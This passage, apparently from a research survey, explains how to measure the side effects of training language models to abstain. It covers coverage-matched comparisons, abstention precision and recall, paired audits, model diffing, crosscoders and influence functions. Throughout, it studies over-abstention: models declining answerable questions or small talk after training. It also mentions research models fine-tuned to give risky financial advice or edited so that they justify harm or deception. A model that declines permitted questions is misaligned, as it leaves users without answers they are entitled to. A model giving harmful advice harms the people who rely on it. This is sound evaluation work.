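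Comparing models at the same coverage, as in the earlier tests of TruthRL against confidence filters, separates how well a model chooses which questions to decline from how many it declines. Zhu and colleagues report one pair with nearly equal coverage. On MMLU, the original LLaMA3 attempted 67.0% of the questions when told in the prompt that it could decline, and CRaFT attempted 62.9%. Although CRaFT attempted fewer questions, it got more right (53.3% against 50.0%) and fewer wrong (9.6% against 17.0%), so it scores higher no matter how heavily errors are penalized.

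The plain method attempted 85.5% of questions, more than CRaFT, so a fair comparison has to match their coverage. One way is to send a random 61% of questions to the original model, which answers nearly everything, and the rest to CRaFT. This mixture would have the same coverage as the plain method, with about 61.6% right and 24.0% wrong. The plain method does better, with 63.9% right and 21.6% wrong. But if it declined more questions at random until it reached CRaFT's coverage, it would get about 47.0% right, well below CRaFT's 53.3%. So neither method is simply worse than the other. They look like two reasonable levels of caution, and the 13.6-point gap in their scores mostly reflects how heavily the score penalizes errors.

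On Natural Questions, the plain method attempted 42.8% of the questions and got 40.2% of those right, while CRaFT attempted 46.5% and got 40.9% of those right. CRaFT's extra right answers came mostly from answering more questions.

An error-coverage curve extends this comparison to every level of caution. The tester has a model answer all the questions and ranks the answers by a measure of confidence. For each confidence threshold, the tester calculates the share of answers that reach it (the coverage) and the share of those answers that are wrong (the error rate), then plots error rate against coverage. In the earlier example of 100 questions, the error rate is 10% at 40% coverage, 23% at 70% and 40% at full coverage. If the model declined questions at random, the curve would be a flat line at 40%.

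If the error rate at coverage $\kappa$ is $e(\kappa)$, the model gives $R(\kappa) = \kappa\,(1 - e(\kappa))$ right answers. Let $R_0$ be this quantity for the original model with a confidence filter, and $R$ the share of right answers from the trained model. The total loss then splits in two:

$$R_0(1) - R(\kappa) = \underbrace{R_0(1) - R_0(\kappa)}_{\text{price of caution}} + \underbrace{R_0(\kappa) - R(\kappa)}_{\text{damage}}.$$

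The loss due to caution is the correct answers the original model would lose if it used its own filter to decline as many questions as the trained model does. Any further loss is damage. If the trained model's point lies on the original's curve, training has only made the model more cautious, and a developer could have got the same result by filtering. Damage can be negative if training taught the model new answers or made it better at choosing which questions to decline.

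LLaMA3's losses on Natural Questions, broken down earlier, give a rough example. The original model lost 9.2 points to caution when the prompt allowed it to decline. The control model lost another 10.1 points at almost the same coverage because of ordinary fine-tuning. To isolate the effect of abstention training, the tester should compare the trained model with the control's curve as well as the original's.

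How much of the loss is attributed to caution and how much to damage depends on the confidence measure. With a poor measure, the original model loses many correct answers at each level of coverage, which overstates the loss from caution and hides some of the damage. It makes sense to use the best measure available and refit it for each model.

Most papers also report only one point on the curve for each trained model. A single point measures the damage at that coverage, but it doesn't show what would happen if the developer wanted more or fewer answers. If a model has an adjustable threshold, as models trained with refusal markers do, researchers can vary the threshold to measure the rest of the curve. Averaging over the whole curve gives a single number, but it can hide that one model is better at 90% coverage and another at 40%.

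Small differences may also be noise. The MMLU test that Zhu and colleagues used has 1,540 questions, so one percentage point is about 15 questions, and a share near 60% has a standard error of about 1.2 points. Comparing the two models question by question gives a more precise estimate of the difference than comparing their totals.

### Questions that a model should decline

All these measures start from questions with a known answer. A model could do well on them and still invent answers to questions that have none. AbstentionBench covers this by labelling each question according to whether the model should abstain, and Kirichenko and colleagues report

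$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{correct abstentions}}{\text{questions that call for abstention}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{correct abstentions}}{\text{all abstentions}},$$

along with F1, which combines the two. Low recall means that the model answers questions it should decline. Low precision means that many of its abstentions are on questions it should answer, so it is the measure that catches over-abstention.

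Recall can reveal harm that accuracy does not. Kirichenko and colleagues compared two models trained for step-by-step reasoning with the models they were built from, and found that reasoning training lowered abstention by 24% on average. One of them, s1.1, also became more accurate on answerable maths and science questions, so a developer who tested it only on answerable questions would have seen only the improvement.

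Precision was generally high for the models tested, which date from 2024 and early 2025, so the paper concentrates on recall. A prompt describing when to abstain also raised recall without a significant loss of precision. But high precision on a benchmark doesn't guarantee few needless abstentions in use, because precision depends on how many of the questions call for abstention. If a share $u$ do, and a model abstains on a share $r$ of those and a share $f$ of the others, its precision is

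$$\frac{u\,r}{u\,r + (1-u)\,f}.$$

With $r$ at 70% and $f$ at 10%, precision is 87.5% when half the questions call for abstention. Wang and colleagues found false assumptions in about 13% of real chatbot questions. If those were the only questions that called for abstention, the same model's precision would be about 51%, so nearly half of its abstentions would be needless. The share $f$ doesn't depend on the mix of questions, which makes it a better figure to report than precision.

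Like the looser measure of over-abstention from Wen and colleagues, though, $f$ doesn't separate known questions from unknown ones.

The benchmark is also too coarse to detect a small amount of over-abstention. It counts replies that express uncertainty or add caveats as abstentions, so a correct but hedged answer may count as one. The language model that judges the replies agreed with human labels 88% of the time. If it mistook 5% of full answers for abstentions, a model that answered every answerable question would appear to decline 5% of them.

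## Finding changes in behaviour that no one was testing for

Each measure above tests for a behaviour the developer already suspects, such as declining questions the model can answer. But several side effects appeared in behaviour few developers would think to test. Steering models towards abstention, for example, made them decline small talk. A developer can search for such changes by running the same prompts through a model before and after the treatment, including prompts that have little to do with facts. Other methods compare two models' outputs or internal features and look for any difference, so the developer doesn't have to guess beforehand what might have changed.

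### A before-and-after audit

The audit needs the original model, the treated model and a control model, which serves the same purpose as in the CRaFT experiment. For fine-tuning, the control is trained with the same settings on the same number of examples, but with ordinary answers instead of "I don't know". For steering, the control is the original model steered equally strongly in an unrelated direction.

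All three models answer the same prompts, with the same sampling settings. If the finished product will include an instruction such as "say so if you don't know", the developer should test with and without it. Most of the prompts should be far from the training data:

| Prompts | Changes to look for |
|---|---|
| Factual questions like those in training | The intended effect, and right answers lost |
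| Small talk | Abstention where the reply needs no facts |
| Fiction and role play | Disclaimers inside the story; flatter or more repetitive text |
| Questions with true premises | Premise denial |
| Questions with false premises | Accepting the premise and inventing an answer |
| Harmful requests | Fewer safety refusals |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | More refusals of either kind |
| Coding tasks | Fewer programs that pass their tests |
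| Long conversations | Repeated disclaimers; abstention that grows with each turn |

Benchmarks of steering side effects, such as SteeringSafety, supply ready-made questions for some of these groups. The developer should write the scoring rules before reading any replies and set aside half the prompts. If an unexpected change seems to appear in replies to the first half, the developer can test it fairly on the second.

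### How many prompts the audit needs

Because the models answer the same prompts, the developer can compare them prompt by prompt. Suppose $b$ answers turn into abstentions and $c$ abstentions turn into answers. Prompts on which both models do the same thing give no evidence about the direction of the change. If the treatment had no overall effect, each changed prompt would be equally likely to go either way, so $b$ would behave like the number of heads in $b + c$ fair coin tosses. McNemar's test, from 1947, compares $b$ with this expectation. *When LLMs get significantly worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to check whether a cheaper version of a model has lost accuracy.

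Their formula for the test's power also gives the number of prompts. If a share $p$ of prompts changes and the net difference is $\delta$, the audit needs about

$$N \approx \frac{(z_{\alpha} + z_{\beta})^2\, p}{\delta^2},$$

where $z_\alpha$ depends on how often the developer will accept a false alarm and $z_\beta$ on how often the test should catch a real change. Suppose 5% of answers turn into abstentions and 2% of replies change the other way, so $p = 0.07$ and $\delta = 0.03$. For 80% power at the 5% level, $z_\alpha = 1.96$ and $z_\beta = 0.84$, which gives about 610 questions. (A test that looks only for a rise in abstention needs about 480.) If abstention rose from 10% to 13% and each model answered a different set of questions, the developer would need about 1,770 questions for each model.

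The number of questions needed depends heavily on how many replies change in each direction. If 12% of replies turned into abstentions and 9% went from abstentions to answers, detecting the same three-point rise would take about 1,830 questions.

Some of those changes have nothing to do with the treatment. Kübler and colleagues ran Llama-3.1-8B twice with identical settings and no deliberate randomness, and 1.3% of its scores still changed because of tiny rounding differences. Moving the model to other hardware or software changed up to 2.8% of the scores. Compressing it changed 8.7%, although its accuracy stayed almost the same (42.5% against 42.4%). A large number of changed replies is therefore weak evidence of harm. It helps to run the original model twice to see how many replies change without the treatment.

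The paired test can also miss changes that cancel out, for example if a model abstains more on famous people and less on obscure ones. Testing each group of prompts separately helps, but only if the developer has thought of the right groups.

Kübler and colleagues recommend dropping questions whose answers are unlikely to change. They ran the original model ten times with some randomness and removed the questions it always got right or always got wrong. This removed nearly half of a 12,032-question test but kept 86% to 89% of the changes that two compressed models later produced. That would save time in a repeated check on trivia, but it's a bad idea in a search for unexpected changes, because it could drop a question like "what's up?", which the original model always answers and where a new abstention would be a surprise.

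Rare changes take many more prompts to find. A developer needs about 3,000 prompts to have a 95% chance of seeing even one case of something that happens once in 1,000 replies. Ten turns from one conversation don't count as ten separate prompts, because an odd reply early on can affect all the later ones.

### Many tests and unreliable graders

A developer who tests 20 behaviours at the 5% level has a 64% chance of at least one false alarm if nothing has changed and the tests are independent. The simplest correction is to divide the level by 20, but each test then needs about 1,160 prompts instead of 610.

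The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. The developer sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank $k$ for which

$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\,q,$$

and reports the first $k$ changes. On average, at most a share $q$ of the reported changes will be false. With 20 tests and $q = 0.05$, p-values of 0.004, 0.005 and 0.007 would all count, because the third is below 0.0075. The simple correction would reject all three.

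Kübler and colleagues also compare ways to combine many tests into one result. Adding up the changed prompts across all tasks works best when every task gets worse, but looking only at the worst task works better when just one does. Adding everything up could be misleading for abstention training, because a rise in abstention on trivia and a fall in refusals of harmful requests would partly cancel if the grader recorded both as "declined".

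Adding prompts to the audit won't remove the error from a biased grader. Suppose the share of hedged answers is 20 percentage points higher in the treated model than in the original, and the grader misclassifies 15% of hedged answers as abstentions. The audit will then show a false three-point rise in abstention, the same size as the effect in the sample-size example. Premise denials cause a similar problem, because a grader may record "there is no such person" as an abstention, a correction or a wrong answer.

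The grader therefore needs separate labels for plain answers, hedged answers, abstentions, premise denials, safety refusals and broken replies, and it shouldn't be shown which model wrote the reply. In the 600-question example, only about 42 pairs change, so a person can read all of them, plus a sample of the unchanged pairs to look for changes the grader missed.

### Lost knowledge or lost willingness

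Che and colleagues required their collapsed models to answer and found that the models could still give most of the answers they had withheld. An audit can use the same test on any question that the original model answered correctly and the treated model declines. To force an answer, the developer can tell the model that it must give its best guess, begin its reply with words such as "The answer is", or block the usual abstention phrases.

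The original and the control also need to be made to answer, because forcing an answer can change accuracy and some of the original's right answers were lucky. Suppose the treated model declines 100 questions that the original got right. When all three models must answer them, the original gets 85 right, the control 80 and the treated model 76. Then 15 of the 100 were answers the original couldn't reliably repeat, five were lost through ordinary fine-tuning, and four were lost through the abstention data. The treated model can still answer the other 76 correctly but declines to.

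The test doesn't work if the model keeps declining to answer or if the questions have no answer. A multiple-choice format makes the treated model look better than it is, because a blind guess is sometimes right.

To find changes that no one was testing for, a developer can examine the model's activations. Shi, Wang and colleagues did this in *Fine-Tuned LLMs Know They Don't Know* (2025) for the opposite problem, a model that stops admitting ignorance after ordinary fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts, and its honesty on unanswerable questions fell sharply. They also trained linear probes to tell answerable from unanswerable questions in FalseQA, whose unanswerable questions contradict common sense. The probes worked well in every layer of the fine-tuned model, and probes trained on the original model worked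 on the fine-tuned one without adjustment.

The researchers conclude that fine-tuning had made the model worse at expressing ignorance but not at recognizing it. Their further evidence is that honesty recovered substantially after only 60 training updates on "I don't know" data. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in reasoning models, which can recognize that a maths problem lacks a necessary condition but still fail to abstain.

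The probe result is fairly convincing for questions that make no sense. It's less clear that the result extends to the knowledge boundary, because a question that contradicts common sense looks odd whether or not the model knows the relevant facts. A probe also shows only that the information is present, and the model may never have used it. When Zhang and colleagues trained models for accuracy, they had to refit their probe to keep it reliable. An auditor should therefore try both the old probe and a refitted one. If only the refitted one works, the information has probably changed form rather than disappeared.

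The quick recovery is weaker evidence, because a model can also learn in 60 updates to decline nearly everything. Shi and colleagues report an F1 score for spotting unanswerable questions and the gap between the refusal rates on unanswerable and answerable ones. If FalseQA contains equal numbers of each, these two figures determine both rates. With $r$ the share of unanswerable questions declined and $f$ the share of answerable ones,

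$$F_1 = \frac{2r}{1 + r + f}.$$

The table gives the results for the HotpotQA model and three remedies. Refusal-aware tuning came after the HotpotQA training, while the mixed version added "I don't know" examples during it. Neuron restoration, the researchers' own method, returns selected weights to their original values and then adjusts them slightly.

| Model | F1 | Gap | Unanswerable declined (calculated) | Answerable declined (calculated) | HotpotQA accuracy |
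|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned only | 56.5 | 23.3 | 50% | 26% | 30.7 |
| Refusal-aware tuning | 68.6 | 20.9 | 86% | 65% | 27.1 |
| "I don't know" examples mixed in | 67.1 | 2.3 | 99% | 97% | 29.2 |
| Neuron restoration | 68.3 | 17.6 | 89% | 71% | 30.3 |

All three remedies raised F1 by more than 10 points, but on this test they did so by making the model decline far more questions of every kind. Neuron restoration lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by only 0.4 points, so a developer who checked just that task and F1 would think it had worked. But the share of answerable FalseQA questions that the model declined nearly tripled. On the other four test sets, neuron restoration widened the gap, so the model did get better there at choosing which questions to decline.

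### Having a model describe the differences

An audit with fixed labels can find only changes that fit the labels. Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, have a language model propose the differences instead. Their method has four steps:

1. Sort a large collection of prompts into groups with similar content, and have both models answer them.
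2. For each group, show a language model about 20 pairs of replies and ask it to describe how the two models differ.
3. Give that description to another language model, along with new replies from the same group, and have it score which model each reply seems to come from.
4. Keep the descriptions that separate the two models better than chance, after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

To test the method, the researchers gave a model hidden instructions to adopt one of 36 personas. The method identified the persona in every run, even from prompts about other subjects. The personas changed the model's behaviour strongly, so the test provides little evidence of whether the method can detect subtle changes.

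They then applied the method to Llama 3 8B after ten edits with ROME, which overwrites one stored fact at a time. A standard personality test with yes-or-no answers had found almost no change. In free text, however, the edited model repeatedly brought up politics in Belarus, Albania and the Soviet Union. It also described entertainers as political figures and was more likely to justify harm or deception. One of the edits involved Tirana, Albania's capital, so the change in subject matter was probably the kind of spillover that ROME's formula implies.

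They also tested a Llama 2 model that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On prompts about values and personality, none of the 135 proposed differences passed the test. On prompts asking the model to continue text about people and other subjects, about 10 of 50 did. The retrained model more often left blanks, gave vague replies or made false statements. Abstention training could plausibly have similar effects, and an evaluation with only trivia questions would miss them.

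Each proposed difference cost about nine cents to generate and check, so the 200 in a full run would cost about $18. The method's main weakness is the choice of prompts, as the Harry Potter case shows. It also relies on typical replies, so it can miss rare failures. A description that passes may still be partly wrong, because if it says that a model is "briefer, more cautious and less accurate", the difference in length alone could be enough to tell the models apart. Pope and colleagues treat the results as leads for targeted tests.

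In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) used 1,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations to compare two ways of describing how models differ. In one, a language model wrote the descriptions. In the other, they were built from the features of a sparse autoencoder. One test model was a version of Qwen-2.5-7B fine-tuned to give risky financial advice. Both methods detected the bad advice, but only the language model method detected that replies had shrunk from an average of 496 tokens to 68 and contained more factual errors. A developer worried about lost detail would want to catch this kind of side effect.

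When applied to a version of Gemma 2 fine-tuned to assume that the user is a woman, both methods found real side effects (shorter, less detailed and sometimes broken replies) but missed the assumption itself, which the replies never stated. A method that examines only outputs can't detect a change unless the prompts make it show up in those outputs.

Amplifying the difference between two models may help with rare changes. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) mentions work by Aranguri and McGrath that does this with logits, the raw scores a model gives each possible next word. In its simplest form, the developer samples from

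$$z = z_{\text{treated}} + \gamma\,(z_{\text{treated}} - z_{\text{original}}).$$

Suppose the original model begins a reply with "I don't know" once in 1,000 times and the treated model once in 100. If the only alternative is to answer, setting $\gamma = 2$ raises the rate to about 50%, so a few prompts would reveal the behaviour. The developer still has to measure how often it occurs without amplification, because people will use the unamplified model.

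### Comparing features inside two models

A change that leaves no clear mark on the sampled replies may still be visible in the activations. The usual tool is a crosscoder, a sparse autoencoder trained on two models at once. It describes both models' activations on a text $x$ with one shared list of features:

$$h_{\text{original}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{original}}, \qquad h_{\text{treated}}(x) \approx \sum_j f_j(x)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{treated}}.$$

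Here $f_j(x)$ is how active feature $j$ is, and the vector $\mathbf{d}_j$ is what the feature contributes in each model. If a feature's vector is close to zero in the original model and large in the treated one, the feature may be new.

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) uses crosscoders to compare the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B. Features specific to the chat model included ones for knowledge boundaries, false statements by the user and missing information. Others responded to specific reasons to refuse, such as requests for dangerous instructions or remarks based on stereotypes. So crosscoders can find changes in abstention and safety refusal without anyone naming them in advance.

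A crosscoder can also show changes that didn't happen. The standard version penalizes large vectors, which can shrink a feature's vector for the original model to zero even though that model uses the feature. Minder and colleagues found that most of the features their standard crosscoder marked as unique to the chat model were false positives of this kind. Limiting the number of active features instead of penalizing large vectors largely fixed the problem.

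Even the better version of the crosscoder missed much of the difference between the base and chat models. When the researchers added all the differences it found to the base model's activations and ran the rest of the chat model on the result, they closed 78% of the gap in predictions near the start of a reply, but only 59% over whole replies. The crosscoder might therefore miss a change that builds up late in a long answer, such as a gradual loss of detail.

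The method also can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different text. This matters for abstention, because Ferrando and colleagues found that fine-tuning probably taught the model to say "I don't know" in response to the base model's existing signal for unfamiliar names. If abstention training made that signal respond to familiar names too, a search for new features could miss the change.

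In *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026) compared models from different developers, reserving some features for each model. In OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B they found a feature for refusing copyright requests, which they hadn't known to look for. Amplifying it made the model refuse to give a peanut butter and jelly sandwich recipe on copyright grounds. Suppressing it removed the refusals, but the model then mostly invented text instead of reciting the real work.

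Most of the features their method flagged did not correspond to any meaningful difference in behaviour, and some of the useful ones appeared in only some training runs. In early tests, the method also had trouble comparing a model with its own fine-tuned version, which is the comparison an audit needs. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) addresses that case by reserving features for the differences between the two models' activations. It found the trained-in change in all ten test models, while an earlier method found it in six. But the experimenters knew what each model had learned, which makes a relevant feature much easier to recognize.

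### Tracing a change to its training examples

Once an audit has found a change, the developer will want to know which training examples caused it. Influence functions estimate this without retraining. If $f$ measures the behaviour and $L(z)$ is the training loss on example $z$, the influence of $z$ is

$$I(z) = -\nabla f^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla L(z),$$

where $\nabla$ is the gradient with respect to the model's weights and $H$ describes how sharply the total training loss curves. A positive score predicts that giving the example slightly more weight will strengthen the behaviour. GRAIT's scores for choosing training examples are similar, but leave out $H$.

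Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, tested whether these predictions hold for abstention. They scored 64,000 ordinary instruction examples by their influence on 300 questions that call for abstention. One high-scoring example asks for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland, and the answer is a refusal because she is fictional. In a low-scoring example, the user asks whether two pieces of music are similar "or not something you know?", and the answer compares them confidently.

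For four models with 1 to 7 billion parameters, they took the 1,600 examples with the highest scores or the 1,600 with the lowest, changed them in one of three ways, and trained again from the start:

- Deletion had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the opposite direction from the prediction.
- Doubling the examples' weight was just as unreliable, and other weights didn't help.
- Replacing the answers with abstentions raised abstention clearly, and replacing them with compliant replies lowered it. Both effects were stronger than when the researchers rewrote random examples.

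The table shows, in per cent, how rewriting answers as abstentions affects OLMo2-7B. Recall and precision are defined as in AbstentionBench. The last column is calculated on the assumption that 45% of the test questions call for abstention, a share inferred from the accuracy figures.

| Examples rewritten | Recall | Precision | Other questions declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.9 | 77.0 | about 11 |
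| Random | 50.2 | 72.7 | about 15 |
| Highest scores | 59.7 | 70.7 | about 20 |
| Lowest scores | 63.3 | 67.7 | about 25 |

Rewriting the lowest-scoring examples made the model decline about 14 percentage points more of the questions it should have answered. Luo and colleagues describe this over-refusal as minor, but the increase was almost as large as the 16-point gain in recall, and overall accuracy at deciding when to abstain stayed at 70%. The rewritten answers came from a fixed set of 80 general abstentions, so the model may have learned to use them too freely.

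Other abilities changed little in the smallest model. Its score on school arithmetic fell from 38.7% to 36.2%, but rewriting random examples lowered it at least as much. The researchers tested abstention and safety refusal in separate experiments, so the results don't show whether rewriting answers as abstentions also changes how a model responds to harmful requests.

The most important finding for an auditor is that removing the examples with the strongest predicted effect doesn't reliably change the behaviour, so the scores can't identify its cause. Many other examples may teach the same thing, or the formula, which describes tiny changes in an example's weight, may not hold for large ones. The scores are still useful for choosing what to rewrite. If an audit found new abstentions in small talk, the developer could use those prompts as the target, rewrite the highest-ranked "I don't know"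 examples as ordinary answers, retrain, and compare the result with that of rewriting random examples.

Computing the scores for a large model takes a lot of processing, but a small one may be able to do the ranking. The 1-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of OLMo2 shared 42% of their highest-ranked examples and 50% of their lowest-ranked ones. Examples chosen with the small model generally worked better than random ones in the other three models too. But the method can't find an unknown side effect by itself, because the developer must first supply examples of the behaviour.
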